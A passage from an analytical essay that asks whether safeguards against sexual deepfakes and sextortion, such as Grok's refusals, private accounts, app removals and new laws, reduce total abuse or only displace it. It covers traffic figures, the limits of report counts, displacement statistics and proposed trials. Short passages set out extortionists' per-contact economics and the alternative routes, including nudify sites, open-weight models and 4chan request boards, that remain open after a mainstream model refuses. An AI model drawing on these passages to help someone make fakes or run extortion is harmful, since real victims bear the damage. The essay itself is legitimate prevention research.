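Suppose that 5% of the abuse Oh counted had moved to the five deepfake sites and the rest had stopped. Those sites would have gained 335 pictures an hour. The effect on them depends on what 79 means:

| | If 79 is the total | If 79 is for each site |
|---|---|---|
| Five sites before | 79 | 395 |
| Five sites after | 414 | 730 |
| X and the five sites before | 6,779 | 7,095 |
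| X and the five sites after | 414 | 730 |
| Change in the overall total | −94% | −90% |

The overall number of pictures would have fallen by at least 90%, but a researcher who watched only the deepfake sites would report that abuse there had almost doubled or grown fivefold. The 5% is invented, and the table assumes that Grok stopped completely, which it did not.

If each displaced picture did 20 times as much harm as the average picture on X, the 5% that moved would cancel the whole benefit. Twenty times seems too high as an average. Nudify tools make fully nude pictures and pornographic videos, while many of Grok's pictures showed bikinis. But Grok posted its pictures under the woman's own photo, where she and her followers would see them, whereas someone who makes a nude picture elsewhere may never show it to anyone. An explicit video that a girl's classmates pass round, however, could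 easily do 20 times as much harm as the average picture on X.

### What traffic to nudify sites can reveal

If many users moved to nudify sites, visits should have risen after 9 January. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue has the best figures from that period. The ten largest sites it identified received 161 million visits between December 2025 and February 2026. The institute did not publish monthly figures, so readers cannot compare visits before and after the restrictions.

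Even a monthly breakdown might not show displacement, because nudify sites get so much traffic that they could have absorbed much of the abuse on X unnoticed. The 161 million visits come to about 75,000 an hour. If each of the 335 displaced pictures took a separate visit, hourly traffic would rise by less than half a percent. If all 6,700 had moved, it would rise by about 9%, which could be mistaken for a busy month.

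Visits directly from X would be a more sensitive measure. These totaled about 1.3 million over the three months, or 600 an hour, so an extra 335 an hour would stand out in weekly figures. This measure would miss people who found a site through a search engine. Some links on X also come from advertisers. Patane found about 45,000 apparently automated accounts promoting a single service, though the most active ones got little response.

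A rise in the use of nudify sites in January could also be misleading. If Grok had drawn customers away from those sites in December because it was free, their return would look like displacement even though use was only going back to normal. Researchers would need figures from the autumn to tell the difference.

No comparable figures exist from the autumn. Indicator reported that ten leading nudify sites received more than ten million visits in October 2025, while the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's ten sites averaged about 54 million a month that winter. The Institute also counted face-swapping sites and general image editors that lacked safeguards, so its ten sites were probably different, and the figures do not show a fivefold rise in traffic.

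The October figure was only 4% higher than six months earlier, even though MrDeepfakes had closed in between. Visits to one of the ten sites more than doubled over roughly the same period, so some of the others probably lost visitors. Customers may be used to changing sites, or new customers may have chosen different sites from earlier ones. Either way, the number of visits hardly changed while mainstream chatbots such as ChatGPT were already refusing these requests.

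### How easy the alternatives are to find

After a chatbot refuses a request, adverts can lead the user straight to another tool. Indicator found more than 25,000 adverts for nudify tools on Meta's platforms in 2025. It later counted at least 11,336 more that had appeared since February 2026. Meta eventually removed 86% of these, but many had already reached users. More than half promoted websites or came from publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta. Patane found that advertisers had also adapted by replacing explicit wording with hints and often using several web addresses for the same service.

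Removing every advert would still leave the largest sites with most of their customers. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that display adverts and social media links together brought only about 6% of visits to the top ten, while more than half came from people going directly to the site. According to Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers*, the most popular services rely on referrals from adult websites and seem to have a steady supply of repeat customers, while adverts mostly promote smaller sites and apps. Adverts may still matter a great deal to a teenager who was not looking for such a tool and might otherwise have stopped at a refusal.

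App stores have made more progress. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* identified 55 apps on Google's store and 47 on Apple's that could undress a woman in a photo. Users had downloaded them 705 million times, although many will have wanted them for harmless purposes such as making avatars. Google and Apple each removed more than two dozen apps. When the watchdog later searched the stores for terms such as "nudify", about 40% of the apps that came up could still undress women or show them scantily clad. But two of the apps identified in January now refused to make nudes, so pressure on the stores had led some developers to add refusals. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found many nudify apps in both stores in March but none when it repeated the searches in June. It warns that ordinary photo editors and face-swapping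 apps can still do the same thing.

Lawmakers have begun to act against the tools. Britain made it a crime to create such images of adults, or ask someone else to, from 6 February 2026, and a law passed in April also criminalises supplying nudify tools. On 1 April people in Britain could still reach 163 of the 181 sites the Institute for Strategic Dialogue had found. Repeating that check would show whether the supply ban has had any effect. The EU's ban on such systems is only a few days old.

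Enforcement will be difficult because the companies register in places such as Belize and the Seychelles and often run several sites each. Lakatos notes in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* that authorities and platforms have shut some of them down, but the trade as a whole has adapted. But nearly three-quarters of the 181 sites depended on one of two American companies for content delivery or hosting. If both refused to serve them, those operators would all need replacements at once, though they could probably find them quickly.

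### Models that nobody can make refuse

Most nudify tools use an open-weight model, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. Someone who runs such a model on their own computer needs no website, payment or account. Researchers have found nearly 35,000 publicly available versions of such models adapted to depict a particular real person. Developers can train future models more carefully, but they cannot recall copies already downloaded.

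Few casual users are likely to have the skill to run such a model, but one skilled person can make fakes for many others. Those who do so on 4chan's request board earn admiration and the title of "wizard". Someone Grok has refused can therefore ask there instead of learning to run a model. This is still more trouble than replying to a photo on X, because they have to find the board, expose their request to strangers and hope that somebody responds.

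### Who would take the extra step?

The people who joined in on X because everyone else seemed to be doing it are the least likely to switch to another tool. They were already on the site with the photo in front of them, and the request took seconds. Once Grok refused, they could no longer join in what others were treating as a joke.

Some of the users who continued after the block look more committed. Fontana and colleagues traced their 1,526 cases to 839 users. The 170 users with more than one case accounted for 56% of the cases, and the nine most active made about 34 pictures each. If a complete block had sent only those 170 to another tool, more than half of the remaining abuse would have moved with them. The other 669 appear once each, but some of them may also be frequent offenders, because the researchers saw only a sample of Grok's conversations. Casual users probably made up a larger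 share in early January, when the trend peaked.

A man who wants to humiliate a particular woman can respond to a refusal by making a fake with another tool and posting it on X himself. X can still detect or remove the picture, so refusal works better against him if the platform also acts quickly. Someone who wants sexual pictures for private use never needed X. One Telegram user quoted by Indicator complained that the public requests would ruin Grok for everyone and belonged "in private groups". Such users had good substitutes, and the block on X probably prevented little of what they do.

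The effect of a refusal also depends on the target. A user who cannot get a new fake of a famous actress can look at one of the many already online, which adds little harm. Fakes of a colleague or a former girlfriend usually do not already exist, so anyone determined to have one must make it or ask someone else to.

Extortionists had little use for Grok on X, because a picture that is already public is worthless as a threat. They care about the price of making one privately. If one person in 200 pays $100, an extortionist takes in an average of 50 cents per contact, so making a fake for every contact would lose money at a dollar a picture. But some nudify sites charge as little as 10 cents, which leaves up to 40 cents per contact for other costs and profit. When a free mainstream model refuses, extortionists lose their cheapest easy option, but the next one is still cheap enough for extortion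 to be profitable.

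## Can anyone tell whether total victimisation fell?

Reports of sextortion and faked sexual images rose in 2025, and the British figures for 2026 are higher still, even though platforms and AI companies were adding protections. The number of reports depends on how much abuse there is, and also on who has to report it, who knows how to and who dares to. Nobody knows how many reports there would have been without the protections, so the rise doesn't show that hardening failed.

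### What the counts include

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC, 2026) publishes the longest American series. In Britain, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) and Childline run Report Remove, where children can report sexual images of themselves. Adults can use the Revenge Porn Helpline, whose figures appear in SWGfL's *Revenge Porn Helpline Handles Record Number of Cases in 2025*.

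| Source | What it counts | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCMEC | Reports of financial sextortion of children | Over 36,000 (2024) | Over 50,000 (2025) |
| Report Remove | Reports with images the child believed were faked | 397 (2025) | 420 (first half of 2026) |
| Revenge Porn Helpline | Reports of intimate image abuse of adults | About 22,500 (2024) | Nearly 25,000 (2025) |

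A change in the law probably explains part of the American rise. The REPORT Act of 2024 required companies to report the online enticement of children, which includes financial sextortion. NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a “wake-up call”* (2025) gives 13,842 reports of financial sextortion for the first half of 2024 and 23,593 for the first half of 2025. Subtracting these from the annual totals leaves at least 22,000 for the second half of 2024 and 26,000 for the second half of 2025. The biggest jump, about 60%, came between the two halves of 2024, the year of the new law. Instagram introduced its private teen accounts in September of that year, so the totals alone could suggest that these accounts made sextortion worse.

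A few companies can also move the national figures. Five companies sent more than three-quarters of the industry reports that NCMEC received, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. If one of them gets better at spotting extortionists, the number of reports goes up even if the number of victims doesn't.

Reports can also fall when victimisation has not. NCMEC finds that offenders now move conversations to private and encrypted apps sooner, and some encrypted apps report little or nothing. Safety measures that drove extortionists from Instagram to such an app could reduce reports without protecting anyone.

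### Reports linked to AI

NCMEC received 6,835 reports linked to generative AI in the first half of 2024, 440,419 in the first half of 2025, and 1.5 million in the whole of 2025. NCMEC says more than 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found suspected child abuse images while scanning data for training AI models. Amazon's reports contained no usable information about a victim or an offender, and the images may show abuse that did not involve AI.

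More than 182,000 other reports concerned people who possessed AI-generated abuse images, made them or tried to make them. Because attempts count, a company that refuses a request and reports the user adds a case to the total, even though the refusal may have prevented the abuse. NCMEC also knows of more than 275 identified victims of such images since 2023. That figure is certainly too low, but it is a count of people, not reports.

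Counting images has a different problem, because one offender can make hundreds of images of one child. Pandey (2026) reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* that the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated child abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The number of children victimised could have risen by more than that, by less or not at all.

### Awareness and silence

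Children have been able to mark an image as faked on Report Remove only since 2025. The label depends on what the child believes, and it covers ordinary photo editing as well as AI. The Internet Watch Foundation's analysts confirmed that 221 of the 397 reports in 2025 and 268 of the 420 in early 2026 contained illegal images, but this doesn't show that the images were made with AI.

Total reports to the helpline rose by 66% in 2025, to 1,894. Childline's director had mixed feelings about the rise because it also meant that more children knew about the service and were willing to use it. IWF's *Think Before You Share Wins Two Major Sector Awards* announces prizes for an awareness campaign after young people's reports rose by 77%. The same charity has therefore presented rising reports both as a success and as a warning, and both could be right.

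Sextortion's growing share of reports suggests that awareness is not the whole explanation. Sextortion featured in 23% of confirmed reports in 2024 and 34% in 2025, according to the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF). If children had only become more willing to report abuse in general, that share should have stayed about the same. It could still have risen without more abuse if publicity about sextortion had encouraged its victims in particular to come forward. By October 2026, sextortion reports had already passed the total for 2025, according to the IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*.

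Police figures would be even more sensitive to changes in reporting. Only 4% of the Revenge Porn Helpline's clients had reported their case to the police, and SWGfL found that 76% of those who did had a bad experience. If better treatment raised the share who report from 4% to 6%, police would record 50% more cases with no increase in abuse.

Surveys can reach victims who never report the abuse. In Henry and Umbach's survey of ten countries, 14.5% of adults said they had experienced sextortion, which implies far more victims than any helpline hears from. But a single survey can't show whether victimisation is rising or falling. If the answers include incidents from years ago, the next survey's result would hardly change even if sextortion stopped completely.

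A better survey would ask a large sample the same questions every year about the past 12 months. If hardening cut the share of young people who experience sextortion in a year by one-fifth, from 5% to 4%, researchers would need about 6,700 people in each of two surveys to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. Thorn's survey of young Americans had 1,200 respondents.

Even exact counts would not show what effect hardening had. If the American figures were exact, 50,000 cases in 2025 could mean that hardening had prevented another 10,000, or that it had prevented none. A fall would be just as ambiguous, because extortionists might have moved to a more profitable kind of fraud. Researchers need an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, such as the synthetic control that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro built for deepfake sites.

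### The weighted displacement quotient

The displacement quotient that Guerette and Bowers used in their review comes from a 2003 paper by Bowers and Johnson. It requires counts of cases before and after a measure for three groups. P is the protected group, N is a nearby group to whom offenders might turn, and C is a control group that neither the measure nor any displaced abuse can reach. With 0 for before and 1 for after, the weighted displacement quotient is:

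(N₁/C₁ − N₀/C₀) ÷ (P₁/C₁ − P₀/C₀)

Dividing by the control group's cases allows for a general rise or fall in crime. Suppose that cases in the protected group fall from 200 to 120, cases in the nearby group rise from 100 to 130, and the control group stays at 1,000. The nearby group's figure rises from 0.10 to 0.13, and the protected group's falls from 0.20 to 0.12:

0.03 ÷ −0.08 = −0.375

There are 80 fewer cases among protected people and 30 more among their neighbours, so displacement has cancelled three-eighths of the gain, leaving 50 fewer cases overall. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix C* explains how to read other results. A result between 0 and −1 means the measure still did some good. Below −1, displacement exceeded the gain, and above 0, the nearby group benefited as well.

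The quotient doesn't measure how large the gain was. If protected cases had fallen only from 200 to 192 and nearby cases had risen from 100 to 103, it would again be −0.375, but there would be only five fewer cases in total. The quotient can also mislead when a protective measure fails. If cases rise by ten in both groups, it is +1, which looks like a diffusion of benefits although both groups are worse off. Researchers therefore have to check first that cases in the protected group fell.

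The quotient also lacks a margin of error. A newer test takes the change in cases in each group, subtracts the change in a control group of similar size, and adds the results instead of dividing them. If the two control groups stay at 200 and 100 cases, the net change is again 50 fewer cases. The standard error, if cases occur independently, is the square root of the sum of the eight counts, √1,150, or about 34. The 95% range therefore runs from about 116 fewer cases to 16 more.

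For the protected group alone, the fall is 80 and the standard error is about 27, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The same data can therefore provide good evidence that a measure protected the people who had it, without showing whether it reduced the total.

Wheeler (2020), in *Amending the WDD test to incorporate harm weights*, adapts this test so that more serious crimes count for more. This suits a measure of total victimisation, because a threat that is never carried out should count for less than a fake nude seen by a whole school. The weighting also makes the result less certain, because a few rare, very serious cases can determine it.

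### Who is nearby online?

For a housing estate, the nearby group is usually the surrounding streets. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement* advises evaluators to choose a group that offenders have a logical reason to turn to. The group need not be a place. For a teenager who makes an Instagram account private, it could be classmates with public accounts, teenagers on Snapchat, young adults, or teenagers in another country.

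In a very large group, ordinary variation will hide the displaced cases, as Pease warned about burglary, but if the group is too small, most displaced cases will fall outside it. The Center suggests trying both a smaller and a larger group.

Following offenders would avoid some of this guesswork. *Measuring Immediate Spatial Displacement*, which draws on a policing experiment in Minneapolis, argues that ordinary evaluations are poor at detecting displacement, partly because researchers design them to find the main effect. It recommends studies that track how displacement happens. A platform could do this fairly easily, since it can see whom a suspicious account writes to after finding a closed profile. It can often tell when someone opens a new account on the same phone, but it can't follow an offender to another app.

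### Why an ordinary trial can exaggerate the benefit

Random assignment does not by itself show whether total victimisation fell. Suppose researchers take 2,000 teenagers with public accounts and make a random half of the accounts private. Without the trial, each half would have had 50 victims. With it, offenders target ten teenagers in the public half instead of ten in the private half, which leaves 40 victims in the private group and 60 in the public group. The total is still 100, but a researcher who assumes the trial did not affect the public half would report that privacy cut victimisation by a third.

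To avoid this mistake, the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 48* advises police to choose a control area where local offenders never go. This is harder with extortionists, who have no obvious geographic limits. French teenagers might serve as a control group for a measure in Britain, but not if extortionists switch languages, which AI translation has made easy.

### Varying the share who are protected

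Economists face the same difficulty when they evaluate help for job seekers, because a young person who gets a job with that help may have taken it from someone else. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, measured this in France by randomising twice. They randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of eligible job seekers to be offered help (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%), then randomly chose which individuals got the offer. If helping some people harms others, job seekers without help should do worse in markets where many of their competitors have it.

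Crépon and colleagues found that people assigned to the programme were significantly more likely to have found a stable job after eight months, which would have looked like a success in an ordinary trial. But the gains did not last and came partly at the expense of people who got no help, so the programme seems to have had very little net benefit.

The same design would work for privacy settings. Take schools with 200 pupils and ten victims a year when every account is public, and assume again that a private account protects perfectly. The risk to a pupil whose account is still public would be:

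| Pupils with private accounts | Complete displacement within the school | No displacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 25% | 6.7% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% |
| 75% | 20% | 5% |

If benefits spread to public pupils, their risk would instead fall below 5% as more of their classmates went private.

No comparable study of online abuse appears to exist, but there has been a large experiment on street crime in Bogotá. In *Place-based interventions at scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 1,919 streets to receive twice the usual police patrols, better services such as lighting and cleaning, both or neither. The interventions lasted eight months. To look for displacement, the researchers compared untreated streets within 250 metres of a treated street with untreated streets farther away, instead of varying the share of treated streets in each district.

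Their best estimate is that the scheme prevented about 100 crimes on the treated streets, but that reported crime in the city rose by about 800, or 2%. The true change could be zero, but the results appear to rule out a fall of more than 2 or 3%. The estimates imply around 900 extra crimes on other streets, or one for every 86 of the roughly 78,000 nearby streets outside the experiment. A small study would almost certainly miss an increase spread that thinly, and the typical earlier study of intensive policing had fewer than 30 treated places. Blattman and colleagues think that even taken together, those studies cannot exclude large increases in crime nearby, which makes the criminologists' reviews less reassuring.

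In Bogotá, property crimes rose by an estimated 990 while violent crimes fell by 177. Either change alone could be due to chance, but the difference between them probably is not. This fits the view that people who offend for money are more likely to move than people who act out of emotion. Extra patrols differ from privacy settings, so the result is only suggestive for sextortion and fakes.

Blattman and colleagues also surveyed about 24,000 residents and found no sign that the scheme had distorted the official crime figures. A trial of school lessons about sextortion would need a similar check, because lessons that tell children where to get help will probably increase reports even if they reduce abuse.

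### Studies that could settle the dispute

To test privacy lockdown, Meta could run a trial with 16- and 17-year-olds who still have public accounts from before the private default. It would switch some of these accounts to private, varying the share from school to school, and let the teenagers switch back. Nobody would lose existing protection. A year later, an anonymous survey would ask all pupils about abuse on any platform, how serious it was, and what they had given up to avoid it.

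This trial would detect displacement to classmates but not to strangers in many countries. Meta would therefore also have to follow the suspicious accounts that approached the pupils and count the people those accounts threatened afterwards.

To test platform friction, it would be better to randomise offenders than victims. Meta could take accounts that fall just short of its current threshold for suspicion and split them into three groups. It would openly block the first group's follow requests, quietly send the second group's to spam, and treat the third group as it does now. It would then count everyone each offender threatened, wherever those people lived. Gangs share accounts and advice, so all the accounts that seem to belong to one gang should get the same treatment. Snapchat and other platforms would have to help trace offenders who left Meta's platforms.

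Researchers testing model refusals cannot ethically let some users make fakes of real people as a comparison group. But companies often introduce changes gradually, and one that is about to strengthen its safeguards could do so country by country in random order. Researchers would record weekly visits to nudify sites from each country, starting well before the change. They would also survey people anonymously about fakes they had made with any tool, because many victims never learn that a fake exists. If the rollout took only a few weeks, the surveys would need to ask about those weeks specifically. The EU's new ban allows a weaker study comparing countries inside and outside the EU, but the ban covers nudify tools as well as mainstream models, so the comparison would not isolate the effect of refusals.

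The three positions predict different results:

| Study | Hardening mostly moves harm | Hardening mostly reduces harm | Hardening burdens victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy lockdown | Public pupils' risk climbs as classmates go private, or offenders threaten as many people elsewhere | Public pupils' risk stays level or falls, and offenders threaten fewer people overall | Lost contacts and income offset much of any gain, especially for people who need to be visible |
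| Platform friction | Obstructed offenders threaten as many people as the others | Obstructed offenders threaten fewer people | Friction prevents at least as much abuse as lockdown, without effort from victims |
| Model refusal | Fakes made with other tools replace those the model refused | Fakes made with all tools fall | Refusal prevents abuse without anyone having to withdraw |

The right-hand column covers only costs and which measures work best, since no trial can settle who ought to bear the burden.

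Partial displacement would be harder to detect than either extreme. In the example from the beginning, half of a school's pupils go private, five cases disappear and two reappear among the other pupils, whose risk rises from 5% to 7%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, researchers would need about 2,200 public pupils in each group, or 22 schools where half the pupils went private and 11 where nobody did. They would probably need many more schools, because one gang can target a dozen pupils at the same school.
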